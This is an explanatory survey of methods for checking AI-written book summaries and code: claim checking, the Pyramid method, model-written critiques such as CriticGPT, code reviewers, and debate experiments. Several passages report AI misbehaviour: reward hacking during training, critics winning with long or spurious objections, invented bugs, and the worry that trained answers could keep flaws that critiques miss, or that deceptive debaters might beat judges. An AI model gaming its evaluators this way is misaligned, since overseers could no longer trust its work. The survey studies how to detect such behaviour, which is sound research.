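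Giving the checker the whole book was also expensive. The run with Claude 3 Opus cost about $1,070, or $1.48 per claim. The readers cost $1.65 per claim, so using the less reliable checker would have saved a developer only 17 cents per claim.

Most claims in real summaries are true, so a checker can look accurate by approving nearly everything. NoCha, a test built from recently published novels, prevents this by pairing claims. Each of its 1,001 pairs has one true and one false claim that differ in a detail, such as whether a character works out what a magical key opens. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so approving everything scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%.

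Extraction seems to work better with stronger models. In one method tested for *LongNovel*, a program cut the summary into short segments, matched each to a stretch of the novel, and passed the summary only if every segment passed. On the longest texts, GPT-5.2-chat scored 75% with this method and 74% when it read everything. DeepSeek-v3, an older model, dropped from 67% when it read everything to 50% with this method, which is no better than guessing.

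The researchers suggest that small errors add up when a checker has to make many decisions, and a short calculation supports this. If a summary is split into 20 segments and fails when any segment is rejected, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of sound segments will pass a flawless summary only 36% of the time. A checker that wrongly rejects 1% will pass it 82% of the time. This method therefore requires a checker that is already very good at judging single segments.

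### What a list of true claims leaves out

A summary can be bad even if every claim in it is true. *FActScore* measures only whether the claims a summary makes are correct, so a summary that said only "Marta has a brother" would score 1. The paper notes that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

Kim and colleagues' readers knew the books, so they could see what the summaries left out. They criticised 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries for omitting something important, and 65% to 85% of the other models'. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored the same when checked claim by claim, with 78% of claims faithful, but readers complained of omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's. The true omission rates are probably higher, because readers wrote free comments and didn't try to list every omission.

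Checking claims one by one also misses problems of emphasis. At least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, overemphasized the end of the book at the expense of the beginning. Some other models gave space to the author's acknowledgements. One summary of *Divine Rivals* ended by thanking the literary agent and the copy editor, which accurately reflects the book's last pages but is useless in a summary of the novel.

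True claims can also mislead in combination. Suppose Marta argues with her brother in the first chapter and he drowns in a storm two years later. A summary that reads "Marta argues bitterly with her brother. Her brother drowns." contains two true claims, but most readers will suspect she was involved in his death. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to include the time, place and cause in each claim where it could. That helps when a summary states a connection between events, but this one only implies it, so there is no claim about the connection to check.

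Evaluators can judge how coherent a summary is without reading the book. For *BooookScore* (2023), researchers had people look for coherence errors in summaries of newly published books, sorted the errors into types, and built an automatic measure in which a language model looks for the same types. But a coherent summary would get full marks on such a measure even if its plot were made up.

Relying on coherence because it is easier to check can make summaries worse in other ways. *BooookScore* found that merging summaries of separate pieces gave more coherent results than updating one summary as the model read on, but that the merged summaries might contain less detail. Kim and colleagues chose merging for its coherence, and omissions became one of their readers' main complaints. A coherence score would not have revealed these omissions, though nobody has shown that merging caused them.

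### Weighing what should be there

To measure omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what a good summary should contain. Passonneau and Nenkova (2003) described a way to make this list, the Pyramid method, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, long before language models could summarize books. Several people each summarize the same source text. An analyst then splits their summaries into content units, each roughly the size of the claims above, and weights each unit by how many of the summaries contain it.

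Suppose four people summarize the novel about Marta. If all four mention the drowning and only one mentions the neighbour who gets the boat, the drowning is a unit with a weight of 4 and the neighbour is a unit with a weight of 1. A new summary is scored on the weights of the units it contains, so leaving out the drowning lowers its score four times as much as leaving out the neighbour. *The Pyramid Method*, by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, makes use of the fact that people choose different things to include. Two summaries with different content can be equally good, and the differences between the human summaries show which content matters most. The method therefore also avoids FActScore's assumption that every fact counts the same.

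Once the list exists, an evaluator can judge the coverage of any number of new summaries without reading the book. But making the list is slow. Wu and colleagues' evaluators took about 13 hours to read a novel and summarize it, so four reference summaries would take about 52 hours, not counting the time to split them into units. For a test set of 26 novels, that is over 1,300 hours, compared with fewer than 300 for all the claim checking in *FABLES*. The work may be justified for a test set, which can be reused for years. But the weights for one novel can't be used for another, so a developer who wanted to reward coverage during training would need four new readings of every book.

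## Written critiques: models that point evaluators to flaws

The Pyramid method requires several people to read the whole book before anyone can measure what a summary leaves out. A critique, which is a written statement of a specific flaw, can reveal an omission to someone who hasn't read any of the book. Suppose a summary of the novel about Marta never mentions her brother's death, and a model that has read the book writes, "The summary leaves out the brother's drowning in chapter nine." The evaluator can open chapter nine, confirm that he drowns, and check whether the one-page summary mentions it. This takes minutes because the evaluator doesn't have to search the book for what the summary left out.

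The saving applies only to flaws that the model reports. If it reports none, the evaluator learns only that this model found nothing.

### Summaries on a set topic

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a passage and to critique such summaries. It learned both tasks by imitating people. One task was to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and a critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

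In the main experiment, the passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The researchers asked evaluators to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could, and to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Some evaluators worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the others, and the same people wrote both honest summaries and ones with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect.

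Evaluators who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The last three rows of the table cover the summaries with planted flaws. For these, the person who planted the flaw judged whether each critique was valid.

| | Working alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which evaluators found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
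| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Finding the extra flaws took little extra time. In an earlier trial, evaluators working alone took 6.27 minutes and found 0.74 flaws per summary, while those with eight critiques took 6.26 minutes and found 1.31. These passages were short enough to read in a few minutes, so critiques could save little reading time. The experiment therefore shows that critiques help people notice more flaws in a text they could have read anyway, but not how well critiques work when nobody has time to read the text.

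Most of the added critiques concerned minor flaws or gaps in coverage. Some were fussy, such as a request to correct "principals" to "principles" and a complaint that the names of a woman's four children were missing. With help, evaluators also found a greater number of serious flaws and inaccuracies, though the increase was smaller. They still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so a developer also needs to know whether critiques help people choose the better of two summaries. Saunders and colleagues had tested this first, using the combined choices of five unaided evaluators as the ground truth. Human-written critiques made individual evaluators significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling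 to show an effect.

### Flaws a model can detect but not state

A person can often tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to explain how. A model might likewise detect that a summary is poor without being able to name the flaw, and then its critiques would be less useful than its judgement. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by comparing three abilities:

- **Generating** is how good the model's answers are on average.
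- **Discriminating** is how good the answers are when the model writes two and keeps the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critiquing** is how good the answers are when the model writes two, then a critique of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less serious valid critique.

All three end in an answer, so the researchers could compare them on one scale. One measure was how often people preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the same model. Generating scores 50% by definition. A perfect chooser between two answers would score 75%, because half the time the ordinary answer is the chosen one, which counts as half a win, and the other half of the time the chosen answer wins.

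On the summaries, models were better at discriminating than at critiquing, and the gap was about the same in small and large models. The researchers therefore found no clear sign that larger models come closer to stating all the flaws they detect. Models were also better at discriminating on a logic puzzle, but they were better at critiquing on six-digit addition and reading questions. In those tests a program checked every critique, so the model could guess at a flaw and have a wrong guess thrown out, but nothing corrected its mistakes in discriminating.

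A developer who rewards answers for surviving critiques would therefore also reward some answers that the model would mark as flawed. With enough training, the flaws left in the answers could be mainly the kinds that critiques don't mention, so the answers would look good to evaluators. As a precaution, the developer could record the model's estimate of how likely each answer is to be flawed, and have people read the source text carefully when that estimate is high but the critiques are weak.

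The estimate is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and mark the summary down without detecting a flaw in it. Critiques can also catch errors that discriminating misses. In a later study of computer code, OpenAI researchers took the 10% of cases in which their best discriminator was most confidently wrong, and found that a critic model still caught the error about 54% of the time.

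Evaluators found flaws less often in larger models' summaries, but as models grew, their ability to critique their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to critique.

### Planted bugs in code

In that later study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of critiques.

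This only works if people can tell a good critique from a bad one, which is hard when they don't know what is wrong with the code. So the researchers had contractors add a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written and describe it as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. When they then compared several critiques of the altered code, they knew at least one problem that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with each other more often about these critiques than about critiques of unaltered code.

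One programming task asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged this check because a folder whose name starts the same way would also pass. A programmer can confirm this in seconds by trying "/safedir2", but might easily have missed the flaw without the critique.

The human reviewers in the study had a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language, and took about 50 minutes to write a critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 62.8% of the time. This was a fairly hard test for the model, because the researchers had chosen bugs that a person had already caught once. (The 63% in OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes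 with GPT-4*, the company's announcement, is a different result: how often people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.)

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor re-rated the answer with the critique in view, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. When second evaluators re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. But they suggest that many errors remain in training data even after a careful evaluator has approved it.

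### Invented bugs

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so much more often than the human reviewers. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 versions of each critique and keeping the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

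Each comment in a critique quotes a passage of the code, so a larger λ favours critiques with more comments. The researchers could make critiques longer or more cautious by changing λ, without retraining the model, but they did not know which setting would give the best training data.

People helped filter out the false claims. In one condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than contractors produced alone. At the same level of thoroughness, contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than the model did at any setting.

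These results concern the quality of critiques, and better critiques don't guarantee better decisions. In a further test, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which worked, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early critic model did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, since they had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but used only one critique of each. Because of the cost, they also did not test whether giving evaluators critiques leads to a better final model.

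### Code reviewers in everyday use

By late 2025 OpenAI had made a successor to CriticGPT part of Codex, its coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reviews every pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) inside the company and more than 100,000 a day outside it. CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code, while the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. This access helped it catch more of the serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Similarly, models that checked claims about novels did better with the whole book than with a few extracted passages.

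The team put precision (the share of comments that are right) ahead of recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer catches), because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

$$P \times S - V - (1-P) \times F$$

P is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if so, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. A comment is worth making when this is above zero, which means

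$$P > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 10. A comment on a bug that would waste an hour is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the flaw would waste only 6 minutes, the comment needs a 94% chance of being right. So a reviewer who makes many small, accurate complaints can still be a burden. Trębacz and colleagues add that the balance is different in training, where automatic checks can tolerate false alarms to catch more errors.

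Several studies have measured how often the comments of such reviewers are useful, but they count different things.

In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues had experts judge 150 comments from automated reviewers against the code. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues analysed about 53,000 comments by three coding agents on open-source projects. The researchers counted a comment as useful if a person marked its discussion as resolved or wrote that the issue had been dealt with. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a similar figure from the appliance maker Beko.

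| Source | What counts as a useful comment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | 53% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Experts judged that it identified a real issue | 61% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person resolved it or said it was dealt with | 71% |
| Beko | Someone resolved it | 74% |

The higher figures use looser definitions. The paper that cites Beko distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault. A developer can close a discussion to clear the screen, or ignore a correct comment because the problem isn't urgent. The experts' figure comes closest to precision in the strict sense, and it means about four in ten comments identified no real issue. Some of the researchers behind the experts' figure work for companies that sell code-review tools, and OpenAI's figures are self-reported.

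Missing knowledge seems to explain many of the errors. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers attributed incorrect comments to a lack of unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% to a lack of information from code or documents outside the pull request.

Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a piece of code. Zhang and colleagues describe 50 pull requests that experts reviewed several times. Each time, the experts found real issues they had previously missed, with no sign that the list was nearly complete. In 41 cases, at least three tools flagged a concern that was not on the experts' list. A developer who scores critics against a fixed list will therefore count some real flaws as false alarms.

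OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written by Codex and 53% of its comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on the model's own work. But the rates cover only problems that the reviewer raised, so they don't reflect bugs that both the generator and the reviewer miss. The researchers also warn that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

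### Critiques of critiques

If an answer is too hard to judge, its critiques may be too. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether critiquing the critiques helps. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. At the first stage, people answered the questions. At the second, others saw two of those answers, with the reasoning, and wrote a critique that ended with their own answer. At the third, others also saw two of those critiques, and so on. In a second experiment, a Qwen2.5 model wrote the earlier answers and critiques, and people did only the last stage. The table shows how often people chose the right answer.

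| Questions | Who wrote the earlier stages | Answering | Critique | Critique of critiques | One stage further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | People | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| English reading | People | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| Harder maths | Smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Harder maths | Larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Harder English reading | Smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
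| Harder English reading | Larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Each stage took people about as long as answering the question, or less, but the later stages use the work of more people. A critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five times as much effort as one answer. The researchers compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort. On the maths questions, a vote among answers scored 82% and a vote among critiques 87%, while the critique of critiques scored 91%. On three of the five types of question, however, the critique of critiques beat the vote among critiques by less than one question out of 64. As with essay marking, much of the benefit came from having more people look at the same work.

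With the models' material, most of the gain came from the first critique, and later stages sometimes made people less accurate. In most cases, people still did better than the models whose work they judged, even though they scored much lower when they answered alone. For example, the larger model answered 63% of the maths questions correctly, and people who read two of its answers got 69% right. The researchers had left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so people often had two different answers to choose between.

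Models were poor at judging critiques themselves. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's critique reached the right answer 56% of the time when the model saw one right and one wrong answer, but 1% of the time when both were wrong. These are small models by current standards. All the questions had short texts and known answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about work that takes hours to read.

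### False critiques that persuade

If a critique convincingly describes a flaw that isn't there, an evaluator may mark down a good answer, and a model trained on that judgement would learn to avoid good answers. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a sound critique of a poor one.

The studies' figures give a rough idea of how often invalid critiques get through. When evaluators had help from model-written critiques, the share of their own critiques that were valid hardly changed, but they submitted more, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every summary in that check contained a planted flaw, so the result doesn't show what happens when a summary is sound. Contractors marked down 24% of "flawless" answers after reading CriticGPT's critiques, but they decided for themselves whether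 each critique was right, so the figure would include any invented problem that convinced them.

People don't accept every critique a model writes. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT deleted many of its comments, and Cynthia and colleagues found that incorrect suggestions were among the most common reasons developers gave for leaving a comment unresolved. Their study would still have counted a mistaken suggestion as useful if a developer accepted it. Those developers also knew the project, whereas someone judging a summary of a novel they haven't read has much less knowledge to check a critique against.

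None of these critics was trained to deceive, so the experiments probably understate the danger from one that was. Ordinary training could also teach a critic to mislead. Saunders and colleagues' model imitated critiques that people had written, but CriticGPT learned to write critiques that people preferred, which rewards persuasive claims as well as true ones. Planted bugs reduce this risk by giving contractors one real flaw to look for, but contractors still have to judge every other claim themselves.

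A false critique is easier to expose when it refers to a specific place, such as a line of code or a page of a novel, because the evaluator can look there. If it claims that a text doesn't mention something, the evaluator can reject it only by finding where the text does. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary of a short story said that a man wanted to "oil up the conversation" with his partner, and the model objected that the story didn't mention this. The model gave this critique the second-highest helpfulness score of the eight it wrote, but the human evaluator marked it as unhelpful. Checking such a claim takes minutes in a short story, but in a novel it could require reading most of the book, unless a second model arguing the other side shows the evaluator the relevant page.

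## Debates about a passage the judge has not read

In a debate, two people or models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. If one debater misdescribes the text, the other can quote the part that shows the error.

### Recent results

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In one experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another experiment tested what researchers call consultancy, in which a single copy argued for one of the statements, the false one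 half the time. Correct choices went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so people who changed their answers at random would also have improved on average. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. When language models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

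Debate can also supply the reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, while the critic's was the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to check the results, not for training.

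When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, as in earlier cases of over-optimisation. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed high for many more training steps. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%. The researchers consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

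In early runs without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

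*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims a developer would have to support before relying on debate training: the model has become good at debating, doing well in debates means it is mostly honest, it won't become much less honest in use, and some errors are tolerable where it is used. Experiments with judges mainly test the second claim, because they measure how often the side with the right answer wins.

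### One story, two answers

The judges in these two studies lacked knowledge or skill, but no text was hidden from them. An older series of experiments hid a story from the judge, which is closer to the problem of judging a book summary.

The stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts that average 5,159 tokens. The question writers read each text in full. Five people then tried to answer each question in 45 seconds, which was enough to skim or search for keywords, and three to five others answered it after reading the whole text. About half the questions count as hard, meaning that most of the people with 45 seconds got them wrong and the careful readers agreed on an answer. When new readers took their time over a sample of the texts, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard questions.

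The debate experiments mostly use questions about old science fiction stories and give the judge two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The right answer is the one given by people who read the story carefully. Ordinary people can answer these questions once they have read the story, so the judge's only disadvantage is not having read it. In most of the experiments, debaters can show the judge short quotations, which software checks against the story. Without this check, a debater could invent a scene and the judge could not tell.

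In one of the studies below, a session ran to about 1,000 words, while the stories had about 5,000. A judge with one question therefore reads about a fifth as much, but someone with five or more questions about the same story might as well read it. Debates could save more reading with a novel. The books in *FABLES* averaged roughly 90,000 words, and their summaries made about 24 claims each. A 1,000-word debate on every claim would add up to about a quarter of the book's length, if debates about novels could stay that short.

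### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say must be tested in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents advising someone on where to go on holiday, with Alice suggesting Alaska and Bob suggesting Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to weigh Bali's beaches against Alaska's summers, because each reply deals only with the statement before it. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line through all the possible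 arguments, and the result is informative only if both sides choose their best argument at each step.

The same procedure can narrow a large dispute to one checkable point. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million), and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. They divide that half again, and after 20 divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up each pair of counts and check whether that last number is prime.

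Irving and colleagues also describe this formally. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that the judge sides with Alice on question q after hearing her statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can win a two-step debate if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

that is, if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add further alternating steps. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The paper proves that the same judge, hearing a debate between perfect players, can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems needing enormous amounts of time but only a moderate amount of memory. The authors treat this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and models are not perfect players.

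When a question is about something too large for the judge to read, "AI Safety via Debate" proposes that the agents reveal small parts of it that they can't fake. The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, with two agents revealing pixels to a simple classifier that acted as the judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Arguments that did not help

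The first tests with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and write arguments. For each question, one argument supported the right answer and another supported the wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and included one to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could look at the whole story in that time, and could click on a quotation to find it in the text.

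Judges who had only the story chose correctly 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Accuracy was 72% to 74% when judges also had quotations, and 68% to 72% when they had both quotations and arguments, so the quotations helped but the arguments did not. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

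The two arguments had been written independently, so neither exposed the other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers recruited 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them five minutes per judgement, again with access to the story. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read both rounds of arguments, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

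One story in that study is about an alien ship that carries off a group of people. A writer claimed that the ship's masters were bounty hunters and quoted real lines from the story about delivering the passengers unharmed. The opposing writer answered that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is absent, but in a debate the first writer could have quoted such a mention if there were one, so a judge can count the missing quotation as evidence.

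### Judges who saw only quotations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the story from the judges altogether. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

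$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the outset and stops scores −1. Being 90% sure scores about −0.15 if the judge is right and −3.3 if the judge is wrong, so false confidence is expensive.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference. Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and showed the judge less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8%. Under the scoring rule, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where they would have scored higher by answering 50% and stopping. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates came after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

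Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at lying. In consultancies, where it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

Model debaters did better in the next study. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers trained 30 human judges, kept 21, and gave them five weeks of further rounds before the test. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% with only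 the question. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

Khan and colleagues tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy by holding a tournament between 20 versions of four models. They rated each debater with Elo, the chess rating system, using only which side the judge chose, so the ratings can be calculated without knowing the right answers. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a greater advantage when they had the right answer, and the judge was more accurate with them, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a similar benefit from training models to win debates on these stories.

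This is the most encouraging result in the series because it suggests that a developer could train models simply to win debates. But the debaters came from models already trained to favour honesty, and the right answer may have had an advantage partly because they were bad at lying. Khan and colleagues say that debate may not work with deceptive models.

The table shows the human results. The last column gives the judges' accuracy when they saw no arguments, but the judges in the first two rows still had the story and quotations.

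| Study | Judges | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | Writers | 90 seconds | 68–72% | Not tested | 72–74% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | Writers | Up to 5 minutes | 72% | Not tested | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | Up to 19 | People | Quotations only | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
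| Michael and colleagues | Up to 19 | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | About 92 (debate) | Claude Opus 4.5 | No story involved | 58% | 49% | 41% before the debate |

### What changed between the studies

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best quotations, while the later studies tested whether a debate helps someone who has neither. Part of the later gain may therefore come from the quotations, which also helped in 2022. The later studies' main comparisons can't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments, because they include no judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments.

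Judges in the later studies never saw the story and scored 84% and 88%, while the 2022 judges could consult it for five minutes and scored about 75%. This may be partly because the later judges had more practice, and Michael and colleagues told theirs the right answer after every session. Khan and colleagues also dropped almost a third of their judges. The later debates gave each side several turns, whereas the 2022 arguments were limited to 500 characters. Time alone is a less likely explanation, because accuracy hardly changed when judges in the 2022 pilots had 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and the arguments still didn't help judges who had five minutes.

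Questions from the judge don't seem to affect accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate or only read the finished transcript. Using finished transcripts saves time, since models can produce them without anyone waiting.

### Why the adviser is wrong half the time

In the consultancy baseline, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who accepted everything would score 50%, so any higher score shows that the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones. If the adviser instead always argued for the answer it believed and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90% without checking anything.

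Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which people reward whatever sounds true. When their human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate would have quoted.

The baseline is also easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that consulting a single untrusted model can itself make people defer to the machine or see only what they expect. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their own baseline is weak in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, so they also let the adviser choose which answer to argue for. The model judge was then equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or the wrong answer, and training on such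 verdicts would reinforce the adviser's mistakes. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge did slightly worse if the adviser was right and much better if it was wrong.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If adding an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 3 points when the adviser is right and raises it by 20 points when the adviser is wrong, debate improves overall accuracy once the adviser is wrong more than 13% of the time.

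### When the judge lacks expertise

When a judge hasn't read the passage, a debate can give them facts from it that they lack but are able to use. More quotations won't help a judge who has all the facts of a mathematics problem but can't follow the reasoning. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with nine sets of 128 questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro debating and equal or weaker models judging.

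Debate beat consultancy on every set, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only on the three sets with a hidden text. On the others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, it had little or no advantage over the judge alone. Even on the sets with a hidden text, judges did better when they could read the article. Khan and colleagues' model judges scored up to 92.5% with the story and 76% with a debate. A model can read a short story in seconds, so a developer who uses model judges should usually give them the text. Debate is more useful for human judges, who take much longer to read it.

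Later work helps explain the mixed results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate improves on consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. According to the 2026 training study's account of the same team's work, debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

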